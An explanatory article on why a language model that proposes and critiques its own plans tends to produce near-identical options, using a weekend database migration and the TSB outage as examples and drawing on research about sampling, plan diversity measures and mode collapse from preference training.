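# Generating genuinely diverse alternatives when a model critiques its own plans

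## How a language model proposes, criticises and revises a plan

A language model is a program that takes in text and predicts what comes next. Chatbots and coding assistants run on language models, and so do agents, which connect a model to tools so that it can carry out a task as well as write about it. An agent usually writes a plan before it acts. Many users ask it to list several plans, criticise each one, and then pick the best.

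The same model proposes, criticises and revises the plan, which may make the process ineffective. If its options are all versions of one idea, choosing the best changes little. If its criticism relies on the same assumptions as the plan, the model may well miss the same problems.

### Moving a database in one weekend

Suppose a company asks an agent to move its customer database to a new host between Friday evening and Monday morning, without losing any data. The agent offers five plans:

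1. Take the application offline, export the database, load it on the new host and switch over.
2. Take a snapshot of the disks, restore it on the new host and switch over.
3. Replicate changes to the new host all week, then switch over on Sunday.
4. Let the new host's own migration tool do the copying, then switch over.
5. Copy table by table with a script that compares checksums, then switch over.

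The five plans differ in their tools, their speed and how long customers stay locked out, but in every one the agent makes a complete copy and then switches the whole business to it at once. The agent has missed at least three other approaches. It could run both systems in parallel for a while and write every change to both. It could move customers in stages, starting with a small group. It could also ask whether the deadline can move.

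Two of the three are standard strategies. AWS's guidance page *Cut over* lists four. In an offline migration, the application stops writing while the data moves. In a flash-cut migration, replication keeps the two databases in step until a short outage for the switch. In an active/active configuration, both databases accept writes, and traffic moves across in small batches. In an incremental migration, the application moves in parts. The agent's five plans are all offline or flash-cut migrations. Active/active takes more work, as AWS notes, and an engineer with one weekend might well reject it, but the agent never presented it as an option.

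Human teams can also fail to put forward alternatives to a plan. In April 2018 the British bank TSB moved five million customers off the systems of its former owner, Lloyds, mostly over a single weekend. Many customers could not get into their accounts and some could see other people's. The law firm Slaughter and May investigated for TSB and found that nobody had presented the board with alternatives to the "big bang" move, according to Computer Weekly's *TSB programme pulled apart in report on IT meltdown*.

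The *Final Notice* (2022) from Britain's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which fined TSB £29.75 million, shows that somebody had considered moving customers in stages, even if the board never saw this set out as an option. TSB avoided a staged move because of the cost and the difficulty of splitting customers between two providers' platforms, and because it believed that Lloyds would resist and that a single move would disturb customers least. Its planners worked backwards from a deadline of the end of 2017, although the contract allowed the bank to stay on the old platform until July 2024. When they fell behind, TSB announced a new date before it had finished the new plan. The FCA traces the immediate faults to configuration, capacity and coding, so the missing options did not cause the outage by themselves. But TSB moved nearly all its customers at once, which exposed them to those faults,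 and it had no way back to the old system.

### Where the text of a plan comes from

A language model works in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the text so far, it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. Software then draws one token at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats. A finished plan is a sample from a distribution of possible plans, and asking again draws another. If nine in ten of the plans that a model would write for the database are copy-then-switch, then five independent draws will all be copy-then-switch about 59% of the time ($0.9^5$). Five plans in a single answer are not independent draws, because the model uses the earlier plans as input when it generates the later ones. This could make the list more varied or more repetitive.

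Temperature is a setting that sharpens or flattens the distribution. If the model gives token $i$ a raw score $z_i$, its probability at temperature $T$ is

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}.$$

If three tokens have probabilities of 90%, 9% and 1% at a temperature of $T = 1$, they have probabilities of roughly 70%, 22% and 7% at $T = 2$. At $T = 0.5$, the leading token has 99%. A higher temperature makes unlikely continuations more likely, but it acts on one token at a time, so it raises the chance of an odd word as well as an odd strategy. Some users can no longer adjust the temperature. OpenRouter, a service that gives access to many companies' models, notes that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 ignores the setting.

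Training determines what the distribution looks like. A base model has learned only to predict text. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a book on training methods, says that it "does not answer you. It continues you." *From Tokens To Agents* (2026) explains that such a model treats an instruction as more text to complete. Given the database request, it might continue with a second request, or with replies on an imagined forum.

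Post-training turns the base model into an assistant, and *What Broke & Why* describes three common kinds. In supervised fine-tuning, the model imitates examples of good responses. In preference tuning, it learns from pairs of its own answers, each marked with the one people preferred. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, it attempts tasks whose results a program can check, such as writing code that must pass tests. All three make some answers more likely and others less likely. One possible side effect is mode collapse, in which a model's outputs concentrate on a few likely answers when many others would be as good.

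Many current models write out reasoning before they answer. Any response from Claude Opus 5.5, for instance, can begin with what Anthropic's *What's new in Claude Opus 5.5* calls thinking blocks. The model samples this reasoning as it does the rest of its text, and the answer depends on it. A model may settle on a choice well before its reasoning ends, though the evidence here comes from one small setting. In *The belief-action gap in language model agents*, Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026) had gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI, find its way through a nine-by-nine grid with a key and a locked door. They interrupted the reasoning at many points and forced the model to name a move. The move it preferred typically stopped changing about halfway through the reasoning. Where the text also announced a decision, the preference had almost always settled earlier, by a median of 523 tokens.

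The words still affected the model's choice. When Okcu and colleagues inserted a sentence asserting that the runner-up move was correct, the model always switched to that move if it had given its eventual move a probability below 0.7. At probabilities of 0.95 or above, it switched in 62.5% of cases. Choosing a step on a grid is very different from planning a database, but the result gives some reason to suspect that criticism written late in a passage is often commentary on a choice already made, and that whatever the model writes first has extra influence.

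### The loop, step by step

*Self-Refine* (2023) describes an early version of the procedure. One model produces an output, gives feedback on it and uses that feedback to rewrite it, then repeats the feedback and rewriting until it meets a stopping condition. The method needs three prompts and no extra training.

*Enhancing LLM Planning Capabilities through Intrinsic Self-Critique* (Bohnet, Kamienny and colleagues, 2025) applies the same idea to plans. The model writes a plan. The same model then receives the problem and the plan, checks in turn whether the conditions for each action hold, and gives a verdict. If the verdict is "correct", the loop stops and returns the plan. If not, the failed plan and its critique go into the next prompt and the model tries again, up to a fixed number of rounds.

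In this version only one plan is ever on the table, and a new one appears only when the model finds fault with the old. That suits puzzles in which a plan either works or fails. The database is a different sort of problem, because a copy-then-switch plan can be perfectly valid and still be a worse choice than moving in stages. A critic that checks validity would pass it, and the loop would end without a single alternative. To compare options, the loop needs more steps:

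1. **Propose.** The model writes a first plan, such as replicating all week and switching on Sunday.
2. **List alternatives.** It writes other ways of reaching the goal.
3. **Criticise.** It looks for what could go wrong with each one, for instance that the new host has never carried a full Monday's traffic.
4. **Revise.** It repairs what it can, perhaps by adding a load test on Saturday.
5. **Choose.** It recommends one plan, or goes round again.

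The output of each step normally becomes part of the input to the next, so the model's first plan is already in its input when it lists alternatives. A revision usually patches that plan and keeps its basic design. For example, adding a Saturday load test to a copy-then-switch plan makes it safer but does not turn it into a staged move.

### Three points of failure

A good option can drop out of this loop at three points. The model may never generate it, may generate it and misjudge it, or may judge it well and then not choose it. Leaving lucky picks aside, the chance of ending with the good option is a product:

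$$P(\text{success}) = P(\text{generated}) \times P(\text{judged best} \mid \text{generated}) \times P(\text{chosen} \mid \text{judged best}).$$

Because the terms multiply, an improvement in one can disappear into another.

Programming shows the split between generation failures and selection failures most clearly, because hidden tests reveal afterwards which answers were right. In *Fewer Bits, More Tries*, Galanti, Susskind and Malach (2026) had a small Qwen coding model write many candidate programs for each task, along with its own tests for choosing among them. On LiveCodeBench, a set of programming-contest problems, 57% of tasks had no correct program among 500 attempts, so no selection method could have solved them. On BigCodeBench, the weak point was selection. Many right and wrong programs gave identical results on the model's own tests, and after 50 attempts, selecting by those tests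 reached 53.5% accuracy, compared with 67.9% using tests from the benchmark. Current models would do far better on both benchmarks, so the method of separating the two kinds of failure will stay useful longer than the percentages.

More variety can also fail to improve the final result. *Where Do Test-Time Scaling and Training Fall Short in Individual Stance Prediction?* (2026) is about predicting which position a particular person takes on an issue. When Google's Gemini Flash was prompted to give several answers with a probability for each, it included the right position 73.2% of the time but picked it in only 34.8% of those cases. A random choice among four would be right 25% of the time. A method that selects by agreement among similar answers included the right position only 33.8% of the time but picked it in 81% of those cases. Multiplying these rates gives an overall success rate of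 about 25% for the varied list and 27% for the narrow one.

*Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers* (2025) defines the generation-verification gap as the share of problems with at least one correct answer among the samples, minus the share for which the system returns a correct answer. On a set of hard geometry problems in *Diagnosing Sampled LLM Reasoning in Formal Geometry* (2026), those shares were 68.9% and 38.0% with sixteen samples, a wider gap than with eight. The 68.9% probably overstates the model's ability, because at least some of the correct answers seem to rest on faulty reasoning. A critic model rejected most of the correct answers it audited, and people who checked 20 of its verdicts agreed with all 20.

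Most plans have no answer key. *When More Sampling Hurts* (2026) argues that without a sound checker, what the model could produce matters less than what the selection step returns, and that a vote among samples can do no better than the model's most common answer. A vote among a hundred database plans would therefore select copy-then-switch again.

In the last of the three failures, the model reasons correctly but doesn't act on its reasoning. In *LLMs are Greedy Agents*, Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues (2025) had Gemma2 27B, a fairly small Google model from 2024, play a game in which each of several buttons gives a different average reward. The model had to score each button with a standard formula, which adds a bonus for having been tried little to the button's past rewards, and press the one with the highest score. Its written reasoning identified the right button 87% of the time.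 In those cases, it pressed that button only 21% of the time, and 58% of the time it pressed the best of the buttons it had already tried. Okcu and colleagues describe three similar moves in their grid, where the model correctly reported that a wall blocked a direction and then went that way anyway. An agent would fail in the same way if it argued persuasively for moving customers in stages and then recommended the Sunday switch.

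The button experiments gave a more hopeful result. Without intervention, the larger Gemma models tried only about 65% of the ten buttons in fifty turns. When Schmied and colleagues made the 27B model try every button once at the start, it performed nearly as well as the standard algorithm. In that game at least, much of the model's poor performance came from never trying some of the options.

### One model without outside help

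The question is whether one model can supply the missing options and judge them fairly without outside help. One model means one set of trained weights, which a user may sample as often and prompt in as many ways as they like. Outside help means a person, a different model, a search tool or a program that checks the result. A missing option must reach the goal by a different mechanism or rest on a different assumption, so a sixth copying tool would not count. A judgement is fair if it would be the same had the plans appeared in another order or had the model started out favouring a different one.

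The restriction is somewhat artificial, because an engineer could paste the AWS list into the prompt. But that only works when somebody already knows which options are missing, and often nobody does when the problem is unfamiliar.

People had to find fault with their own plans long before language models did. Organisations appoint devil's advocates to argue against a favoured plan, intelligence agencies make analysts test their evidence against several hypotheses at once, and psychologists have asked one person for a second estimate to see whether it repeats the errors of the first. This research separates questions that the model's loop combines, such as whether a critic has to believe the criticism and how much a second opinion is worth when it comes from the same person. The comparison is limited because a human dissenter has a different career and different information, while a second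 sample from a model comes from the same weights. The experiments with one person are perhaps the closest match, since the second estimate also draws on no new information.

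## What makes one plan different from another

Two plans can differ in their wording, their actions, the mechanism or assumptions they rely on, and the conditions under which they fail. The agent's first database plan was to take the application offline, export the data, load it on the new host and switch over. "Pause the service, dump the database, restore it and cut over" is the same plan in other words. Using a disk snapshot instead of an export changes the actions. Moving a tenth of the customers at a time changes the mechanism, the way the plan gets from the present situation to the goal. It also removes an assumption, a condition the plan needs but does nothing to bring about. The first plan works only if the new host can carry the whole business on its first try. If the host fails during a staged move, nine-tenths of the customers may still be on a working system.

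Comparing mechanisms, assumptions and failure conditions is the better way to tell whether two plans are genuine alternatives, because differences in these are what make an alternative useful. Somebody who asks for a second plan may want a fallback, which is useless if whatever ruins the first plan also ruins the second. *Planning with Partial Preference Models* (Nguyen, Do and colleagues, 2011) gives the example of software that chains together several web services. If one chain breaks, the software needs a substitute that the same fault has probably not taken down. Other people want to know what they would give up by choosing their favourite plan. Comparing two ways of copying the same data tells them very little, because both involve nearly the same sacrifices.

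Comparing plans by mechanism can give a different answer from comparing them by failure conditions. Replicating changes all week is similar in mechanism to the offline export, because both end in one big switch, but a slow export would make only the offline plan fail. Staged migration and running both systems in parallel have different mechanisms, but both fail if the application sends queries that the new database cannot run. Whether two plans are different therefore depends on what somebody is worried about. The agent's five plans give a manager at least two options if the worry is how long the copy takes, but only one if it is Monday's traffic, because all five depend on the new host surviving that traffic.

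A plan's mechanism is usually easier to check than its failure conditions, because a reader can find the mechanism in the plan itself. A list of failure conditions depends on what its writer knows. When a model writes the list for its own plan, it may well leave out a condition it overlooked while planning.

### Hard cases

A genuine alternative must be different from the existing plans, which rules out paraphrases, and it must also be workable. A plan is workable if somebody could carry it out with the time, money and permissions available, and it would probably reach the goal. A program that strings together random commands would produce plans with almost nothing in common with the agent's five, but none of them would move the database.

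A straw option is one that no informed person would choose, listed beside a favoured plan to make sure that plan wins. Straw options are harder to rule out because they can be both feasible and different from the favoured plan. For example, hiring hundreds of temporary workers to retype the customer records has a different mechanism from copying them, fails in different circumstances and might just about work. An author can also turn a good option into a straw one by describing it badly, for instance by proposing a staged move without a way to direct customers to the right host.

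One way to check an option is to name a realistic circumstance in which an informed person would choose it. Running both databases in parallel passes this check, because a company that could not tolerate any outage might accept the extra work. Nguyen and colleagues offer a more formal version, comparing seven plans by time and cost. Two are both slower and more expensive than another plan in the set, so nobody choosing on those criteria alone would pick them. Only three of the other five are best under some weighting of time and cost. If nothing else matters, four of the seven plans are therefore padding.

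"Do nothing" deserves a fair entry in the list, with the drawbacks of waiting beside it, even though it often looks like a straw option. Staying with the old host fails if the company's contract ends on Monday, but staying for another month is workable if someone simply chose the deadline. TSB, for instance, had years left on its old contract. Staying also rests on an assumption absent from the five copying plans, that the old host will do for now.

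Whether "ask first" is a different plan depends on the question. An agent that adds "get approval before switching" has added a step to the same plan. Asking whether the deadline can move is an alternative to starting work, because it may open up plans that the instructions seemed to exclude, provided the answer can arrive before Friday evening. But the question doesn't supply another way to move the data, so an agent that lists five kinds of copying and one question is left with only copying if the answer is no.

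### Distance between plans

Computer scientists had to express these intuitions as calculations when they wrote programs that search for plans. An automated planner works from a formal description of a starting state, a goal, and a list of actions with the conditions each one needs and the effects it produces. *Bridging the Gap between Structural and Semantic Similarity in Diverse Planning* (2023) credits Srivastava and colleagues with an early (2007) proposal to compare plans by their shared actions, the states they pass through, or their causal links. A causal link joins an action that makes a fact true to a later action that needs that fact.

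Nguyen and colleagues, whose paper extends that work, measure how far apart two plans are in their actions with a fraction:

$$\text{action distance} = \frac{\text{number of actions found in only one of the plans}}{\text{number of distinct actions in the two plans together}}.$$

The distance based on actions is 0 when two plans contain the same actions and 1 when they share none. The distance based on causal links uses the same formula, with links in place of actions. For states, the simplest version compares the two plans step by step and averages the distance between the states they have reached. Each extra step in the longer plan counts as a distance of 1.

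In one worked example, two plans share two of their four distinct actions, which gives an action distance of 0.5 and a causal-link distance of 4/7. A third plan shares no actions with the first, so their action distance is 1, but their states overlap, so their state distance is only 13/18.

In the database example, the action measure ranks the two alternatives in the wrong order. A planner might describe the agent's first plan as four actions (stop the application, export, load, switch) and the snapshot plan, a near-duplicate, as three (snapshot, restore, switch). The two plans share one of six distinct actions, so the distance between them is 0.83. A staged move, which is a genuine alternative, could repeat the original four actions for one group of customers after another. Unless the description records which customers each action covers, the set of actions is the same as in the first plan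 and the distance is zero.

Comparing states does better here, because only the staged move passes through a period with customers on both hosts. Comparing causal links should come closest to comparing mechanisms, but a link includes the names of the actions it joins, so a snapshot and an export produce different links even though both supply the copy that the next step loads. To count them as equivalent, someone has to redescribe both as "make a full copy", and no formula determines how general that description should be. Nguyen and colleagues point out that comparing actions requires only the plans, while comparing states requires a way to simulate them and comparing causal links requires a theory of the domain. A plan that a language model writes in ordinary prose comes with neither a simulator nor a domain theory.

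The diversity of a set of plans can be measured by the average or the smallest distance between pairs. The planners in the same paper searched for sets in which every pair was at least a chosen distance apart. This is stricter than requiring a high average, because a single pair of near-duplicates violates it. Finding the plans one at a time, with each required to differ from all the earlier ones, solved many more problems than searching for the whole set at once, but a bad set of early plans could make the next one impossible to find.

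### Good and different

Engineers who planned sewers and land use arrived at a similar idea for a different reason. In *The Use of Optimization Models in Public-Sector Planning* (1979), the civil engineer E. Downey Brill argued that mathematical models leave out important parts of a planning problem, so the plan a model ranks highest may not be the best. The best plan may even be one that the model ranks as inferior on every objective it contains. Discarding four of the seven plans above is risky for this reason, since one of them might prove best once somebody considers, say, which tools the staff already know.

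Brill and two colleagues, Shoou-Yuh Chang and Lewis Hopkins, kept the models but used them differently. Their paper *Modeling to Generate Alternatives* (1982) starts from the observation that a problem often has many solutions that score almost equally well but involve drastically different decisions. Some of those solutions may be much better on the issues that the model omits. The paper's method, called Hop, Skip and Jump, finds the best solution first. It then relaxes the target a little and searches for a solution that makes as little use as possible of whatever the earlier ones used. *Energy Scenario Exploration with Modeling to Generate Alternatives (MGA)* (2019) gives the second step as

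$$\text{minimise } \sum_{k\in K} x_k \quad \text{subject to } f_j(\vec{x}) \le T_j \text{ for all } j, \quad \vec{x}\in X.$$

$\vec{x}$ lists the decisions, such as how much of each power source to build, and $K$ indexes those that earlier solutions used. Each $f_j$ is an objective such as cost, $T_j$ is its limit (the best value found plus some slack), and $X$ is the set of feasible solutions. The constraints exclude random plans and most straw options, and the sum steers the search away from solutions it has already found.

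Someone still has to choose the slack. Chang, Brill and Hopkins tried 5% and 10% above the lowest cost for a wastewater system in *Methods for Generating Alternative Solutions to Water Resources Planning Problems* (1981), and *Revealing design archetypes and flexibility in e-molecule import pathways* (2025) also uses 10%. *Modeling to Generate Alternatives for Robustness* (2025), a study of power networks, notes that a larger slack gives the search more room but may let in worse solutions. For the database, the slack might be a few more hours of outage or an extra week of engineers' time. With no slack, the copying plan that needs the least outage or engineers' time would probably win every round.

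Chang and colleagues also point out that an earlier method by Church and Huber measured how far each alternative was from the optimum but ignored how far the alternatives were from one another. A language model that has to avoid its first plan could easily make the same mistake and return five versions of a staged move.

Hop, Skip and Jump can vary only the decisions that somebody has written into the model. If the variables cover only which copying tool to use, it will never produce "move the deadline", however much slack it is allowed. A language model has the advantage that it could suggest anything, because it has no fixed list of decisions. But unlike Hop, Skip and Jump, it doesn't guarantee that each new plan meets the target and differs from the last.

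### Counting the options

Once somebody has sorted a model's plans by mechanism, the variety in them is easy to calculate. The effective number of options is

$$N_{\text{eff}} = e^{H}, \qquad H = -\sum_i p_i \ln p_i,$$

where $p_i$ is the share of plans that use mechanism $i$ and $H$ is the Shannon entropy, a standard measure of how evenly the shares are spread. Suppose that a model writes a hundred database plans, of which 90 copy everything and switch, 5 run both systems in parallel and 5 move customers in stages. Then

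$$H = -(0.9\ln 0.9 + 0.05\ln 0.05 + 0.05\ln 0.05) \approx 0.394,$$

and the effective number is $e^{0.394}$, or about 1.48. Three equally common mechanisms would give 3.

The effective number of 1.48 is a fair summary for someone who will see only a handful of the plans, most of which will be copying plans. It understates the set's value to someone who will read all hundred and needs only one good staged plan. The effective number also depends on how the plans are sorted. For the agent's original five plans, it is 5 if they are sorted by tool, 1.65 if the replication plan counts as a flash-cut migration and the other four as offline, and 1 if they are sorted only by whether the whole business switches at once.

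Banayeeanzade, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Sampling More, Getting Less*, add the requirement that an answer be acceptable. If $V$ is the set of valid responses to a prompt $x$, they define

$$\text{Val}(p) = \sum_{y\in V} p(y\mid x), \qquad \text{Div}(p) = \frac{e^{H(\tilde p)}}{|V|}.$$

Validity is the probability that the model gives a valid response. Diversity is the effective number of valid responses divided by the total number of valid responses that exist. The distribution $\tilde p$ is the model's distribution after discarding invalid responses and rescaling the rest. If 20 of 100 database plans would lose data, validity is 0.8. If the other 80 split in the same 90:5:5 proportions as before, and there are four workable mechanisms in all, diversity is 1.48 divided by 4, or 0.37.

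A program that writes random commands would score close to zero on validity, however varied its output. The opposite failure, valid output with hardly any diversity, is also common. Banayeeanzade and colleagues report that GPT-5.5 repeatedly answered "Valparaíso, Chile" when asked for a random city.

Their definition needs some adjustment before it can apply to plans. It counts complete texts, so fifty paraphrases of one plan would count as fifty responses unless one first sorts them by mechanism. It also treats all valid responses as equally good, which workable plans seldom are. Finally, it requires the size of $V$. The researchers know every valid answer for some of the paper's tasks, but nobody has a complete list of the ways to move a database. For plans, one can probably calculate only the effective number of workable mechanisms, without the division.

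### Similarity scores

Sorting thousands of responses by hand is slow, so researchers often use embeddings to compare them. An embedding is a list of numbers that a model computes from a text. Training arranges these lists so that texts with related meanings point in similar directions, if one pictures each list as an arrow in a space with hundreds of dimensions or more. The cosine of the angle between two arrows is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. For $n$ responses with embeddings $\mathbf{z}_1,\dots,\mathbf{z}_n$, the mean similarity is the average over all pairs:

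$$\frac{2}{n(n-1)}\sum_{i<j}\frac{\mathbf{z}_i\cdot\mathbf{z}_j}{\lVert\mathbf{z}_i\rVert\,\lVert\mathbf{z}_j\rVert}.$$

Comparing every pair among five plans means calculating ten similarity scores. This takes little compute and doesn't require defining categories, but a high score may mean only that the texts share a topic. For example, a plan to move a database in one night and a plan to move it over six months both mention hosts, customers, data and downtime.

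In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) studied more than 70 language models, 25 of them in detail, on 100 open-ended requests drawn from real conversations with chatbots. Each model answered each request 50 times. In 79% of cases, the average similarity among one model's answers to one request was above 0.8, compared with 0.1 to 0.2 for answers to unrelated requests. Between pairs of different models, average similarity ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. Two of Alibaba's Qwen models produced the same motto for a social media page, word for word.

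In their best-known example, Jiang and colleagues asked 25 models for a metaphor about time. They report that the answers formed two clusters, one around "time is a river" and a smaller one around "time is a weaver". If models are this uniform, asking a second model for another idea will often produce the same idea.

Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) object in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* that almost any two sensible answers to the same request would score as more similar than a baseline of unrelated texts. They instead compared answers to the same request that expressed different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief. The median similarity of these pairs was 0.703 when Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 sorted the answers by idea, and 0.723 when a clustering program sorted them by their embeddings. Between 20% and 32% of the pairs scored above 0.8.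 A score of 0.8 is therefore only about 0.1 above the median for different ideas, and much of the similarity in the original study came from the shared topic and format.

The original study's pairs exceeded 0.8 two to three times as often as Schaeffer and colleagues' pairs of different ideas, so the effect is smaller under the stricter comparison but still present.

The two-cluster finding held up less well. Schaeffer and colleagues collected 750 metaphors about time from 15 newer models and had Claude Fable 5 label what each one compared time to. A river appeared in 80.5% of them and a weaver in 13.6%. In 2,150 answers that the original researchers shared, the figures were 90.2% for rivers and 3.3% for weaving. Both sets had one dominant idea and many rare ones, which is arguably more lopsided than two clusters. Time was also among the least varied of the twelve topics Schaeffer and colleagues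 tried. They find the rare ideas encouraging, because a different prompt may draw out ideas that a model already produces occasionally. Rewording the request did increase the measured variety.

The rare ideas came largely from answers that offered several metaphors at once. The effective number of comparisons was 6.23 across all the answers but only 1.86 among the 617 that gave a single metaphor. Of the 37 things to which the models compared time, 26 appeared only in answers with several metaphors, and most of those answers came from five of the fifteen models. Asking a model for a list of plans may likewise produce ideas that single answers almost never contain, but plans, unlike metaphors, also have to work.

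Neither study measured how varied people's answers would be. People have called time a river since antiquity, so a model that does the same might reflect human habits fairly accurately. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect human answers in a small pilot but discarded them because they suspected that language models had written most of the submissions.

Davey, Adelöw and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem in *The Multilingual Artificial Hivemind* by using answers that volunteers had written for an existing dataset. They compared these with answers from 23 open-weight models to 390 prompts in 13 languages, using the same embedding model as the two earlier studies. Answers from different people had an average similarity of 0.657, answers from different models 0.750, and repeated answers from one model 0.857. The fairest comparison is between different people and different models, because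 one person can't answer the same question afresh fifty times. On that comparison, the models' answers were still 0.093 more similar. The gap between one model and several people also appears in a measure that counts shared strings of characters instead of using embeddings.

That makes it hard to attribute the whole effect to shared topics. However, the human baseline has only about three answers per prompt, and the study includes no proprietary models. Davey and colleagues also ran into the problem of random plans. Of 253 pairs of models, only eight were less alike than the people were, and all eight included one of two very small models whose answers in languages other than English often broke down into gibberish.

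On balance, Jiang and colleagues were right that models repeat themselves and one another, but their 0.8 threshold could not establish how often the ideas were the same. An average similarity of 0.8 among five plans is also nearly uninformative, because it could come from four copying plans and a staged move or from five loose paraphrases. Labelling each plan by its mechanism would distinguish these cases, but a model usually has to do the labelling. Schaeffer and colleagues warn that a model's judgements shift with the wording of the prompt and tend to favour text like its own. A model that treats an export and a snapshot as two strategies when it writes its list may well do the same when it checks the list for variety.

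## Why a trained model's options bunch together

A model might keep suggesting copy-then-switch simply because people do. If nine in ten migrations in its training text work that way, a model that imitated the text faithfully would suggest it nine times in ten. But assistants are often narrower than the text they learned from. *Generative Monoculture in Large Language Models* gives the example of models writing only positive reviews of books that had a mixed reception. Changing the sampling settings or the prompt did not fix this, and the paper suggests that the likely cause is alignment, the part of post-training that fits a model to people's preferences.

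### Raters who like familiar text

Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, trace part of the problem to the people who rate answers for preference tuning. Psychologists have long known that people like what is familiar and easy to process, so an answer may earn a higher rating just for being conventional. A base model's probability for a text is a reasonable measure of how conventional the text is, because the model has learned to predict ordinary writing. For a given prompt, Zhang and colleagues therefore write the reward that raters give to a response $y$ as

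$$r(y) = u(y) + \alpha \ln b(y) + \epsilon.$$

Here $u(y)$ is the true quality of the response $y$, $b(y)$ is its probability under the base model, $\alpha$ is the strength of the raters' bias, and $\epsilon$ is noise that depends only on the prompt.

Preference training looks for a new model $\pi$ that earns a high reward without moving too far from the base model:

$$\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}[r(y)] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,b).$$

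The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far apart the two distributions are, and $\beta$ sets the penalty for moving. The best solution multiplies each response's base probability by $e^{r/\beta}$ and rescales the results so that they add up to one. In that product, the bias term becomes $e^{(\alpha/\beta)\ln b(y)}$, which is just $b(y)^{\alpha/\beta}$. The noise is the same for every response to a prompt, so it cancels in the rescaling. This leaves

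$$\pi^*(y) \propto e^{u(y)/\beta}\; b(y)^{\gamma}, \quad \text{where } \gamma = 1+\alpha/\beta.$$

Any positive bias makes $\gamma$ greater than 1. Equally good answers share the same exponential factor, so among them the trained model's probabilities are the base model's raised to the power $\gamma$ and rescaled. Sampling whole answers from the base model at a temperature of $1/\gamma$ would have the same effect.

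Suppose three equally good plans have base probabilities of 50%, 30% and 20%, and $\alpha$ is twice $\beta$, so $\gamma = 3$. Cubing the probabilities gives 0.125, 0.027 and 0.008, and dividing each by their sum gives about 78%, 17% and 5%. The effective number of options falls from 2.8 to 1.9, even though no rater thought the first plan was better.

This gets much worse when the starting probabilities are unequal. Suppose copying, running in parallel and moving in stages begin at 90%, 5% and 5%, and each counts as a single answer. At $\gamma = 3$, the model proposes copying 99.97% of the time and each of the others about once in 5,800 plans. True quality also counts, so a better plan can offset some of this effect. But a staged move would have to be better than copying by $\alpha\ln 18$, or about $2.9\alpha$, just to keep its original odds of one to eighteen against it.

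To test for the bias, Zhang and colleagues used HelpSteer, a dataset in which each response has separate ratings for correctness and overall helpfulness. They formed 6,874 pairs, each with two responses to the same prompt that had the same correctness rating. Within these pairs, the response to which a base model assigned a higher probability tended to have the higher helpfulness rating. The estimate of $\alpha$ was 0.57 ± 0.07 with Llama 3.1 405B as the base model and 0.65 ± 0.07 with GLM 4.5.

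This is good evidence that conventional text gets higher ratings, but we can't infer from it how large $\gamma$ is in practice. The test used log-probability per token, while the formula uses the log-probability of the whole response, and developers choose different values of $\beta$. Correctness is also only part of quality. A clearly written answer may be both more probable and more helpful, in which case some of what was measured as "bias" is a deserved higher rating.

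Biased raters are only part of the problem. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that maximising the average reward is enough by itself to push a model towards collapse, and that the KL penalty limits this only if developers tune it carefully.

Post-training may mostly harm what a model writes, rather than how it judges. According to *Is the Judge Its Twin?* (2026), it makes a model's own writing more predictable but barely increases the model's preference for predictable writing when it acts as a judge. A model that almost never proposes a staged move might therefore still rate one fairly.

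### Why a higher temperature doesn't undo it

Even if preference training acts like a low temperature, raising the temperature doesn't reverse it, because software draws one token at a time from a vocabulary that consists mostly of bad continuations. A higher temperature makes those continuations more likely too. Raising the temperature would work if software could draw whole answers from a list of good ones.

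At some point in a plan, the usual good token might have a probability of 97%, a rarer good one 2%, and a thousand bad ones might share the remaining 1%. A temperature of 2 takes the square root of each probability and then rescales the results to sum to 1. The usual token falls to 23% and the rarer good one rises to only 3.3%, while the bad tokens together take 74%, though each is still unlikely.

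Banayeeanzade and colleagues call this a failure of shape calibration, in which a model puts too much probability on a few good tokens and leaves the other good ones in a long tail, mixed with bad ones. The usual remedy is to cut off the tail, for instance by keeping only the fifty most probable tokens. That works only if the good tokens rank above the bad ones, which the researchers call order calibration. Often, some bad tokens rank above good ones.

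In a test of the ranking, Qwen3.5-35B wrote a story and was forced to try each candidate for the next token in turn, finishing each version with its most probable continuation. A judge model then decided whether each version made sense. Bad tokens appeared near the top of the ranking and good ones tens of thousands of places down, so any cutoff had to admit bad tokens or discard good ones. Larger models ranked the tokens only slightly better.

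The two failures can occur separately. When Llama 3.1 8B was asked to name a random US state, it ranked valid tokens above invalid ones. A filter that was given only the number of valid tokens at each step, and kept that many from the top of the ranking, recovered the full range of states without errors. The same filter fell short with random digits, so the ranking was wrong there as well.

Small losses at each token add up over a long answer. Banayeeanzade and colleagues prove this for a simplified case in which the good tokens always rank first, their probabilities fall geometrically, and the number of good choices at each position is fixed. If a model must almost never produce an invalid answer, then

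$$\text{Div}(p) \le e^{-mc},$$

where $m$ is the number of positions with more than one good choice and $c$ approaches $\ln 2$ as the tolerance for invalid answers approaches zero. Each such position at least halves the share of valid answers that the model effectively covers. After ten of them, the share is at most about 0.1%.

Real text doesn't satisfy the proof's assumptions, but the pattern held when Olmo 3 7B generated strings of two, three and four random digits. Keeping the strings valid reduced their variety more as they got longer.

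The model does assign some probability to good alternatives. In another experiment, Banayeeanzade and colleagues allowed only tokens that their test had labelled valid at the first two steps, then generated the rest normally. Average diversity, measured with embeddings, rose to 0.40, compared with 0.33 for the best ordinary cutoff and 0.25 with no filter. Two better-chosen tokens near the start were apparently enough to produce some new answers, though the results varied a lot from case to case.

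### Which stage of training does the narrowing

Early researchers mostly blamed preference training. Kirk and colleagues, for instance, found that learning from human feedback left outputs less varied than supervised fine-tuning did. Comparing training stages across different companies' models is hard because the data differ along with the method. Olmo 3, an open family of models, allows a better comparison because its developers published the model after each stage.

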